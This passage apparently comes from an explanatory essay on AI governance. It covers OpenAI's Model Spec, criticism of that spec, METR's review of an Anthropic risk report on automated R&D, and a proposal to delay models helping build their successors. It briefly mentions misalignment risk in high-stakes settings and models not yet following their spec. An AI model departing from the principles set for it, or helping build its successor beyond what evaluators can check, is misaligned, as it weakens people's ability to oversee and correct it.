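Like the goals in the 2001 design, the Spec can be read and revised by people. But it is a document about the model, not a part of the model that determines what it does. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), reported that OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. The company is looking for training methods to help them learn the principles.

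The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's new Model Spec was much like the old one, which he considered solid. But in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness in a document meant for unfamiliar situations, where a model most needs help.

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models, and METR, an independent evaluator, reviews parts of them. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic's next report, published in August, was 186 pages long, and its most formal analysis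 was of misalignment in high-stakes settings, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

Companies could also wait before letting a new model help build its successor, an approach similar to Yudkowsky's controlled ascent. Evaluators could use the time to repeat tests like those of Liu and colleagues on the new model. How much this improved safety would depend on how well the tests predicted the behavior of a more capable successor.
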